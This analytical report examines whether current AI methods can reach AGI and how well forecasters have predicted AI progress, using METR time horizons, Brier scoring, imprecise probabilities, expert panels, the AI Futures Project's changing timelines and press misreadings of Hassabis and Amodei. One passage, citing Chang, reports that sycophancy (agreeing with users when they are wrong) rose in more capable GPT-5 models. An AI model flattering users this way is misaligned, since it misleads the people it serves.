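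None of these dates is a date for AGI. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and most employers want a higher success rate. If b is 1 in METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Even a model with a 50% horizon of a full work-year would have a 99% horizon of 20 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately.

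The calculation also assumes that other kinds of work follow the same curve as METR's mostly software tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Progress on another test, WeirdML V2, did not accelerate in the same way, although the period before reasoning models was too short for a firm conclusion.

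Completing one long task is also different from doing a job for a long time. An accountant's year consists of thousands of short tasks, many of which she does better in December because of her experience earlier in the year. A 2,000-hour programming project with clear instructions tests part of this ability, because a model would have to keep track of a great deal of earlier work, but it doesn't test whether the model could take over the accountant's job.

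The trend might also reach a horizon of a work-year without anyone being able to show it, because measuring a horizon that long may be impractical. Paying one professional $100 an hour to attempt a single 2,000-hour task would cost $200,000, and METR would need many tasks and many people. Cotra noted in March that METR already had to estimate how long humans would take on many of its longest tasks.

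### Does a reasoning model count as scaling?

Better measurements wouldn't settle an argument about what counts as scaling. The best example is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models account for much of the progress since September 2024, and people on both sides can claim to have predicted it.

Someone who believes in scaling can point out that a reasoning model is still a transformer that produces one word at a time, and that developers got better results from reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, by using more computation. Someone who expected scaling to fail can reply that developers had to find something else because larger pretraining runs were no longer enough. Altman could now say that reasoning models were the breakthrough he called for in 2023, and Amodei could say that no breakthrough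 was needed.

Chang distinguishes the scaling view from the reasoning-model view but thinks both leave the underlying kind of system unchanged. He argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at imitating deliberation without adding the control layer he believes AGI requires. Part of his evidence is that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, rose as models in OpenAI's GPT-5 line became more capable. Sycophancy is a real flaw, but it doesn't show what kind of system a model is, because intelligent people can also be sycophantic.

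Sarma and colleagues describe two camps whose expectations overlap. People who think current methods are sufficient expect "incremental architectural improvements along the way", while the more moderate of those who think they are insufficient expect "improved architectures" to close the gap. Both groups could therefore see the same change to a model as support for their view. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, doubt that benchmark curves can show whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of larger budgets.

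One way to decide whether a new training technique counts as scaling is to estimate how much more computation the old method would need to match it. If the technique does the same job with a fifth of the computation, it has the same effect as a fivefold increase in scale, so it is reasonable to call it scaling. If the old method would never catch up at any scale, the technique is a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues report that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than from a few inventions like the transformer. By this test, most recent improvements look like scaling.

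The test is hard to apply to the biggest advances. To find out whether reasoning models were a breakthrough, a developer would have to train a 2022-style model with as much computation as Astra had and see how well it performed. No company has much reason to spend that much money on an obsolete design. A developer could instead extrapolate from smaller models of the old kind, but that has all the usual problems of predicting abilities.

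A simpler solution is to count only methods that were public by a chosen date. "Will methods that were public in December 2022 be enough?" and "Will methods that are public in December 2026 be enough?" are different questions, and reasoning models belong only in the second. A developer who chooses the date in advance can't later change which methods count to suit the result. Companies' secret methods would still cause disputes, but these would at least be about facts.

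### Which versions of the question are nearly settled?

Evidence has nearly settled some versions of the sufficiency question in favour of scaling. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI already exists. Strong evidence also supports the more demanding claim that current methods can produce systems that outperform most educated adults on short, well-defined cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Until OpenAI's Astra, ARC-AGI-3 was the best remaining reason to doubt this claim. The main gap in the evidence is that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it built Astra.

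The answer to at least one version of the question is almost as clearly no. Pretraining alone fails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition at any scale, because it gives a model no way to store new experience. This doesn't count against current methods as a whole, since scaffolds and frequent updates might supply the missing memory.

DeepMind's "Competent" level, which means matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, is harder to judge. Models have passed it in much of programming and mathematics, but when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The evidence leans towards scaling reaching this level, because AI is still improving at the work where it falls short. It isn't conclusive, because that improvement could level off before AI reaches the level.

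Whether a system meets OpenAI's charter definition of general intelligence depends on which work counts. If "most economically valuable work" includes nursing and construction, hardly any of the evidence about language models applies. If it covers only work done on a computer, the relevant evidence includes the 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents with that success rate are far from outperforming the staff who assigned the tasks.

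With all current methods allowed, it is still unclear whether AI can meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because nobody has shown that notes and searchable records can replace lasting memory for a year. The question is even further from settled for Hassabis's definitions. Proofs of famous conjectures are some evidence that AI could eventually match Einstein, but other people posed those conjectures, and Einstein's achievement included finding the question. Hassabis's January definition also required an athlete's control of a body, which the proofs don't test.

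The choice of definition can matter more than any of this evidence. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. The two medians were 69 years apart, although the researchers had the same public evidence about AI in both cases.

### Is the uncertainty of 2023 out of date?

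A critic could object that "we don't know" was a sensible answer in 2023 but has since become a habit. In March 2023, nobody had built a model that could reliably work through a long problem. Now AI proves theorems that specialists had failed to prove, and it succeeds half the time on day-long programming tasks. A developer that still gives the same answer may not be paying attention to the evidence.

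The AI Futures Project's forecasts make this objection more pressing. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7.

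Much of the objection is right. Developers can no longer claim to be unsure whether language models can plan, handle unfamiliar problems or find new mathematics. Anthropic's 2023 estimate of "greater than 10%" for human-level AI by 2033 would be far too vague as a current forecast, though it is still compatible with the evidence. A developer who is still uncertain should be uncertain about less than before and able to name what is left, such as lasting memory or the judgement to choose a research direction.

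But Lifland and colleagues' forecasts don't settle whether current methods are enough, because an AI that takes over AI research might reach AGI by inventing a new method. The forecasts also depend heavily on a single estimate from one company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration, from all causes, of anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold.

The question has also changed since 2023, because people kept using the phrase "current methods" as the list of methods grew. Developers never found out how far the 2023 recipe could go, and some of the old uncertainty has disappeared because nobody is asking about that recipe any more.

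### What would change a fair-minded person's mind?

An observation should change someone's mind only if one side expected it more than the other did. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if scaling is enough) / P(observation if it isn't)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that scaling is enough, and METR reports a 167-hour time horizon in September 2027. She might think this result had an 80% chance if scaling is enough, and a 60% chance even if AI still lacks lasting memory, because METR's tasks are self-contained. Her odds would rise by a factor of 0.8/0.6, which takes her to only 57%. This is why so much progress has left the argument unresolved. As Sarma and colleagues note, both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising.

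Suppose a model spends six months in an ordinary job and improves about as much as a new employee would, using only methods that were public in December 2026. She might have given this result a 50% chance if scaling is enough and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would multiply her odds that scaling is enough by ten, raising her probability to 91%. If a serious attempt failed instead, her probability would fall to 34%. These numbers are invented, but one long trial like this could plausibly provide more evidence than several further doublings of the time horizon.

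Sarma and colleagues would test whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do well on new kinds of problem, causal reasoning, and long tasks with many steps. Good results would favour scaling, while a plateau despite huge increases in computation would favour the sceptics. They add that nobody can reliably distinguish real generalisation from a sophisticated mixture of familiar examples. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already meet part of this test.

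If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will have grown a hundredfold by the end of 2028. If models by then can finish month-long programming projects but are no better than today's at learning a job or judging which research is worth doing, that plateau will make the case that something is missing much stronger than it is now. The case would be stronger still if a new design then outperformed the current one on those abilities with the same amount of computation. If models instead improve at messy work as fast as they do at programming, even from a lower level, the sceptics will have little evidence left.

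Some useful evidence already exists inside the companies. OpenAI could strengthen one side's case today by disclosing whether Astra needed a new kind of method.

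## How do forecasters treat a statement of uncertainty?

Forecasters attach probabilities to events with deadlines and check afterwards how accurate they were. Most would accept that nobody knows whether current methods can meet the harder definitions of AGI. But they object to a bare "we don't know", because a speaker can say it whether she puts the chance at 5% or at 80%. A government might pay for a small study if it heard 5%, but rewrite its budget if it heard 80%. The statement also can't turn out to be wrong, so listeners can't use it to learn whether to trust the speaker next time.

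### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event, it is:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Suppose four people forecast an event that has a true chance of 60%.

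| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

If a forecaster states a probability p and the true chance is q, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the event's unpredictability, which no forecaster can avoid. The second term grows with her error, so she can't expect to improve her score by stating a number she doesn't believe.

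Someone who answers "50%" to every question always scores 0.25. In this example, that beats every forecast above 70%, so admitting ignorance is safer than being confidently wrong. But a listener learns almost nothing from it, and it scores much worse than a good forecast when the evidence is strong. If the true chance were 95%, a good forecaster would expect to score about 0.05. An answer can also be well calibrated without being useful, since someone who says "50%" about a hundred coin tosses is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone bet on them.

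In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If the solution holds, the squared error is 0.04 for a forecast of 81%, 0.16 for the median forecast and 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. Saying "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the 30% forecast. One question can't show who is the better forecaster, though, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

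Confident predictions can be as hard to score as vague ones. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report*. The last was "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that nobody will be able to grade it. Benaich does grade his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But in 2027 he could call the AGI prediction a success or a failure just by choosing a definition.

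The sufficiency question may also be impossible to settle. If someone builds AGI with current methods, the answer is yes, but if someone gets there first with a new method, nobody will find out whether the old ones would have succeeded by the deadline. Forecasters can instead ask whether the first system to meet an agreed definition will use only methods that were public in December 2026. That question has a clear answer as long as the company discloses how it built the system. It differs slightly from the original question, because a new method might reach AGI a year before current methods would have, but it is close enough that a developer could give a probability for it today.

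### When a single number claims too much

Forecasters who insist on a number may be asking for more precision than the evidence supports. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. Insurers can estimate the odds of a house fire from records of past fires, but forecasters have no comparable record from which to estimate how often attempts to build AGI succeed.

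Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that this distinction affects how people bet. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, while another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain that, because it implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, when the two chances have to add up to 100%.

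Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a rational person can hold a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%, instead of one number, which they call imprecise probability. The thinner the evidence, the wider the range. A single number doesn't show how good the evidence is. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a boxer she has never heard of winning a fight, even though she knows far more about the coin. Anthropic's 2023 estimate of "greater than 10%" for human-level AI within a decade is effectively a range from 10% to 100%.

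One well-known objection to ranges, made by the philosopher Adam Elga in 2010, is that they let people turn down free money. Suppose someone puts the chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI at 10% to 80%, and is offered two bets. The first pays $3 if scaling is enough and costs $1 if it isn't, and the second reverses those terms. This person can refuse the first because it loses money on average if the chance is 10%, and refuse the second because it loses money on average if the chance is 80%. Yet anyone who takes both is certain to gain $2. Defenders of ranges reply that the person should consider the two bets together. That works when the person knows both are coming, but people often face real decisions one at a time.

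Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a model learns a job as well as a new employee, and that this result is ten times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. The result would move a range of 10% to 80% up to about 53% to 98%. But it wouldn't move a range that includes every probability between 0 and 100%, because some starting probability in that range leads to each final one. Someone who claims to know absolutely nothing can therefore never learn from evidence, so a range has to exclude some probabilities at the start to be useful.

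Ranges are also hard to grade. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues showed in 2012 that, under fairly mild conditions, no single-number score rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If human-level AI arrives by 2033, a forecast of "greater than 10%" could get a Brier score anywhere from 0.81 to a perfect 0, depending on which probability in the range a judge picks.

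For questions about time, a good compromise is for forecasters to give several dates or durations, each with its own probability. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, does this for the gap between AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than one year, a 50% chance that it will be less than four, and a 75% chance that it will be less than ten. The forecast is very uncertain, since its middle half runs from one year to ten, but a gap of thirty years would still count heavily against it.

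The case for giving a range of probabilities is strong when a forecaster demands a choice between 37% and 38%. It supports a developer who says only "we don't know" much less, because even philosophers who represent ignorance as a range give it an upper and a lower bound.

### What panels and platforms predict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the broadest regular survey of expert forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its eighth round, which the institute described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, included a question about when AGI would arrive. Lee reports that the panel's median answer was 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that does better than the top tenth of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at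 no more than five times the human cost.

That date looks surprisingly late for a forecast made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Part of the reason is the definition, under which a system could be brilliant at law, accounting and chemistry and still fail for being too expensive. The panellists also answered before GPT-6 Astra's release and the autumn's mathematical proofs, and some of them would surely give an earlier date now.

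The panel has had trouble with wording before. In 2025, its members had to predict how many of them would pick a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, members who expected little progress had no option that fitted their view, though this doesn't affect the later question about dates.

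Forecasting websites tend to give earlier dates. Metaculus combines the predictions of all its users, and Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They argue that such dates are probably too early, because a website needs criteria that someone can check, and a checkable target is usually narrower, and so easier to reach, than AGI as most people understand it. Betting markets have other problems. Few traders want to tie up their money for a decade, and when there are few traders, a rich one with shares in AI companies could manipulate the price.

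The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues also examines why experts disagree. Some of the disagreement is only apparent. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because one is forecasting when a system will exist and the other when it will change the economy. The main real disputes the review identifies are about whether current methods are enough, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve after reaching human level. Even people with similar training in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data.

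Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AGI to transform society and people who don't are often disagreeing about history, including whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Another year of benchmark scores won't settle those questions. But Fisher and Severini were writing before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and some of the dispute has since turned out to be about facts. For example, people's views on whether AI could find new mathematics depended partly on temperament in 2024 but no longer do.

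Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the expert panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A developer whose staff resembled this panel would therefore have two reasons to say "we don't know", and could describe them separately.

### Are insiders better informed or biased?

Sarma and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among "credible forecasters", and regard heavy investment as an informed bet by people who stand to lose money. They also think the companies are in the best position to measure how much AI is speeding up research. But they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

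A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* goes much further, arguing that AI executives' dates deserve as little weight as tobacco executives' claims about the safety of tobacco or cryptocurrency executives' claims about the future of cryptocurrency. AI executives do have an incentive to predict early dates, since a company that expects AGI soon is easier to sell to investors. But the comparison isn't very close, because tobacco executives denied what independent scientists had already found, whereas outsiders don't have access to much of what AI executives know about their next models.

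Independent forecasters can also be biased. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (80,000 Hours) compared several groups of forecasters, including Samotsvety, a team of successful superforecasters who have studied AI closely. In 2023, Samotsvety gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, much higher than other superforecasters did. Its members may have known more, but 80,000 Hours notes that they also have a particular interest in AI. People who think a technology will fizzle out rarely spend years studying it. The other superforecasters had shown skill at predicting elections and wars a year or so ahead, but that skill might not carry over to an unprecedented event.

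An insider's advantage probably depends on the question. Someone who has used an unreleased model knows a lot about what AI will be able to do in six months, but much less about whether a missing idea will turn up by 2030, because no company can find that answer in its own results. On whether scaling is enough to reach general intelligence, a developer's researchers are closer to well-read outsiders than their access suggests.

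A speaker's bias can also make a statement more believable when the statement goes against that bias. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. When Hassabis says that one or two big inventions may still be needed, he gives up some of the excitement that a confident yes would produce, so his doubt is a little harder to dismiss as salesmanship than Brockman's certainty.

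### Forecasts that have come due

The best check on forecasters is their record, which so far is mixed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on catastrophic risks in which superforecasters and domain experts made hundreds of predictions. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, graded the predictions that had come due. Groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, although both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend.

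Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters. "Nothing will change" would have been a terrible forecast for AI since 2024. But the second rule's success is a reason for some skepticism when an expert explains why a steady trend is about to break.

Another group of forecasters did quite well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts with benchmark results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, which consists of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

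Todd found much larger errors over a longer period. He compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

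Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the expert panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by December 2027. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.86 if the September solution holds. He thinks he went wrong by assuming that progress would fall between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster trend continued.

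His comparison isn't neutral, since he chose which forecasts to include and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. It also includes successes for the cautious side, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, is less flattering to company leaders. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions, and only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Elon Musk wrongly predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was also wrong that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. If all five forecasters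 had been 90% sure, their average Brier score would be 0.65. A person who answered "don't know" to each, meaning 50%, would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better.

This doesn't really contradict Todd. The website grades each forecast as right or wrong by its deadline, so an event that comes eight months late counts the same as one that never comes, whereas Todd's rule of thumb allows for delay. The sample is also tiny, and the website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest.

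Older failed predictions were off by decades. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many more. It includes only failures and predictions that are still open, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. But it shows that eminent researchers have been confidently wrong about AGI before, which is a fair reason for any forecaster to widen their forecast range.

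Sceptics also have a poor recent record, although fewer of them give dates. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. If the September solution holds, that date was about 28 years too late. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that it would happen soon, Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Someone who thinks an event is fantasy presumably gives it a chance of 1% or less, and a 1% forecast scores 0.98 if the event happens. Ruling out a particular achievement with unusual confidence can therefore score as badly as Musk's unusually confident prediction.

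### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in more detail than almost anyone else. It became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers thought its writers expected AGI that year. The writers later added a note that began "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later.

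A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be earlier than their median year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post by one of the team, suggested thinking of the AI 2027 scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

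The table shows median dates for AGI from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project. The dates come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The project reconstructed some of the early figures from other forecasts.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
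|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates changed again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's dates had moved slightly earlier and that its members felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved.

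Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo had lowered his probability for the same event from 25% to 23%. Even in the most aggressive version of the team's August model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. The team couldn't confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

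Others revised their forecasts at about the same time. Sentinel, a forecasting group, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a simple extrapolation of the speed-up implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted in late 2025 that automated researchers could discover how to learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more restrained, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

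A large revision isn't in itself a sign of bad forecasting. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown that if a rational forecaster's current probability is p, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time she learns the answer. At 23%, that comes to about 0.18. A jump from 23% to 35% adds only 0.014 to the sum, and a jump to 50% adds 0.073. Kokotajlo would have had to go to 65% for one report to account for as much movement as he should have expected over the whole period.

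More troubling, the revisions often go in the same direction several times in a row. A rational forecaster can't predict which way she will next revise her forecast, because if she could, she would revise it now. Lifland's median became earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows similar runs in a larger group, whose members mostly chose earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in 2026. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date chose an earlier one. These weren't independent judgements, because they had all seen the same new models, but long runs still suggest that forecasters respond too little to each piece of news.

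Mowshowitz thinks this is what happened in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up for months, and Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find when it looked inside. In Mowshowitz's view, many forecasters were making an update they should have made earlier, but some then overcorrected by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

### Were those who named no date right?

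A developer who never gave a date for AGI could find this reassuring. A careful and well-informed team grew more confident in August and had to abandon its forecast in November. Anyone who had said "we don't know when" would not have needed to revise that statement in either month.

But the developer avoided embarrassment only by saying nothing that a METR report could contradict. In November, Lifland and colleagues' readers learned that a single estimate about one company had been surprising enough to move the forecast by more than a year, which also showed how much the forecast depended on that estimate. They could not have learned this from a developer that gave no forecast. They could see the size of the mistake because there was a number to compare it with.

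Kokotajlo's revisions are also smaller than they look. His median stayed between 2027 and 2030 from November 2020 to January 2026, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the arrival of reasoning models and several scares about a slowdown. A reader who ignored every revision and remembered only "probably around the end of the 2020s" would have had a stable and fairly bold forecast that ruled out most of what AI researchers were predicting in surveys. It may still prove wrong. Lifland's changes are better evidence for declining to name a date, since his median moved by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. But even he could have said in 2021 that he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

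So the revisions support refusing to name a year, but not refusing to give any probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as scenarios to plan for, as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. That makes exact numbers less important, but planners can't prepare equally for everything, so they still need to know whether an early arrival is a remote possibility or close to an even chance.

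The revisions have even less to do with whether scaling is enough. Forecasters moved their dates in November mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up research. Faster research can produce a missing idea sooner, but the idea is still necessary. A developer could have accepted the November revision in full and still said, with as much reason as in October, that it didn't know whether a new idea was needed.

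## How do the press and the public read hedged statements?

Most people know a developer's statement about AGI only from a headline or a single quoted sentence, and the speaker doesn't choose which one. Demis Hassabis, for example, gave much the same view in San Francisco in December 2025 and at Davos in January 2026, yet some reporters presented him as a champion of scaling and another grouped him with people who think language models will never lead to AGI.

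### One view and two opposite stories

In December, Hassabis said that scaled-up current systems "could be the entirety" of AGI. But Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes him as suspecting, in the same talk, that "one or two" big breakthroughs would turn out to have been necessary "in addition to scaling". He meant breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go.

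Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed'* led with a different line from the talk, that developers must push scaling "to the maximum". Hassabis did say that, but he wasn't claiming that scaling will be enough. Further down, the reporter wrote that Hassabis said scaling alone "will likely get the industry to AGI", but suspected one or two other breakthroughs would be needed. That sentence contradicts itself, because scaling alone won't reach AGI if other breakthroughs are needed. The reporter had changed "could" to "will likely", which presented the outcome Hassabis thought less probable as the one he expected.

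Other outlets dropped more of the doubt when they picked up the remarks. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* mentioned the breakthroughs only in its fifth paragraph. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis makes his stand clear on AI scaling*, from the trade site Telecom Live, credited Business Insider, called his position "unmistakably clear" and left the breakthroughs out of its summary. The headline of Axios' *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025) was about timing. Someone who skimmed these headlines could easily conclude that AGI was close and that scaling would produce it, though Hassabis had said that it was five to ten years away and that scaling probably wouldn't be enough.

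Seven weeks later, in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that Hassabis and Yann LeCun had both asserted that large language models "are not a path to human-level intelligence". Kahn added that LeCun "went further", and quoted Hassabis as saying that "maybe" one or two more breakthroughs were needed. But Kahn's article doesn't mention that, in the Davos talk Kantrowitz transcribed, Hassabis said he was sure large models would be a key component of AGI and disagreed with LeCun by name.

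Kahn also reported that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" AGI. In Kantrowitz's transcript, Hassabis used those words about inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. His definition of AGI includes such feats, so Kahn's paraphrase is fair by that definition. But a reader who thinks AGI means matching a competent office worker would think Hassabis was much more pessimistic than he was.

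The same article says Dario Amodei told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In a transcript of his joint session with Hassabis from the World Economic Forum, Amodei said "I don't know", then that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. He may have made a stronger claim elsewhere at Davos, but if Kahn was describing this session, the article also omitted Amodei's three hedges.

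Reporters have to shorten what people say, and "he is unsure but leans towards no" makes a poor headline. Hassabis made his statement easy to shorten by putting its two claims in separate sentences that each sounded complete. It matters which claim reporters put in the headline. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that a misleading headline can affect what readers remember and infer, even when the article is accurate.

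### An old forecast reported as new

On 12 October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The article dates the revision to January 2026, but the headline is in the present tense and the opening reads "now he's moved it". By October, Kokotajlo had published two newer forecasts, both with earlier dates for AGI than the January one.

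The dates were wrong even as of January. Voss reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved by seven years, but it had moved by about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030. Voss also wrote that Kokotajlo expected autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s, but in August, Lifland and colleagues had given his median for an automated coder as November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030.

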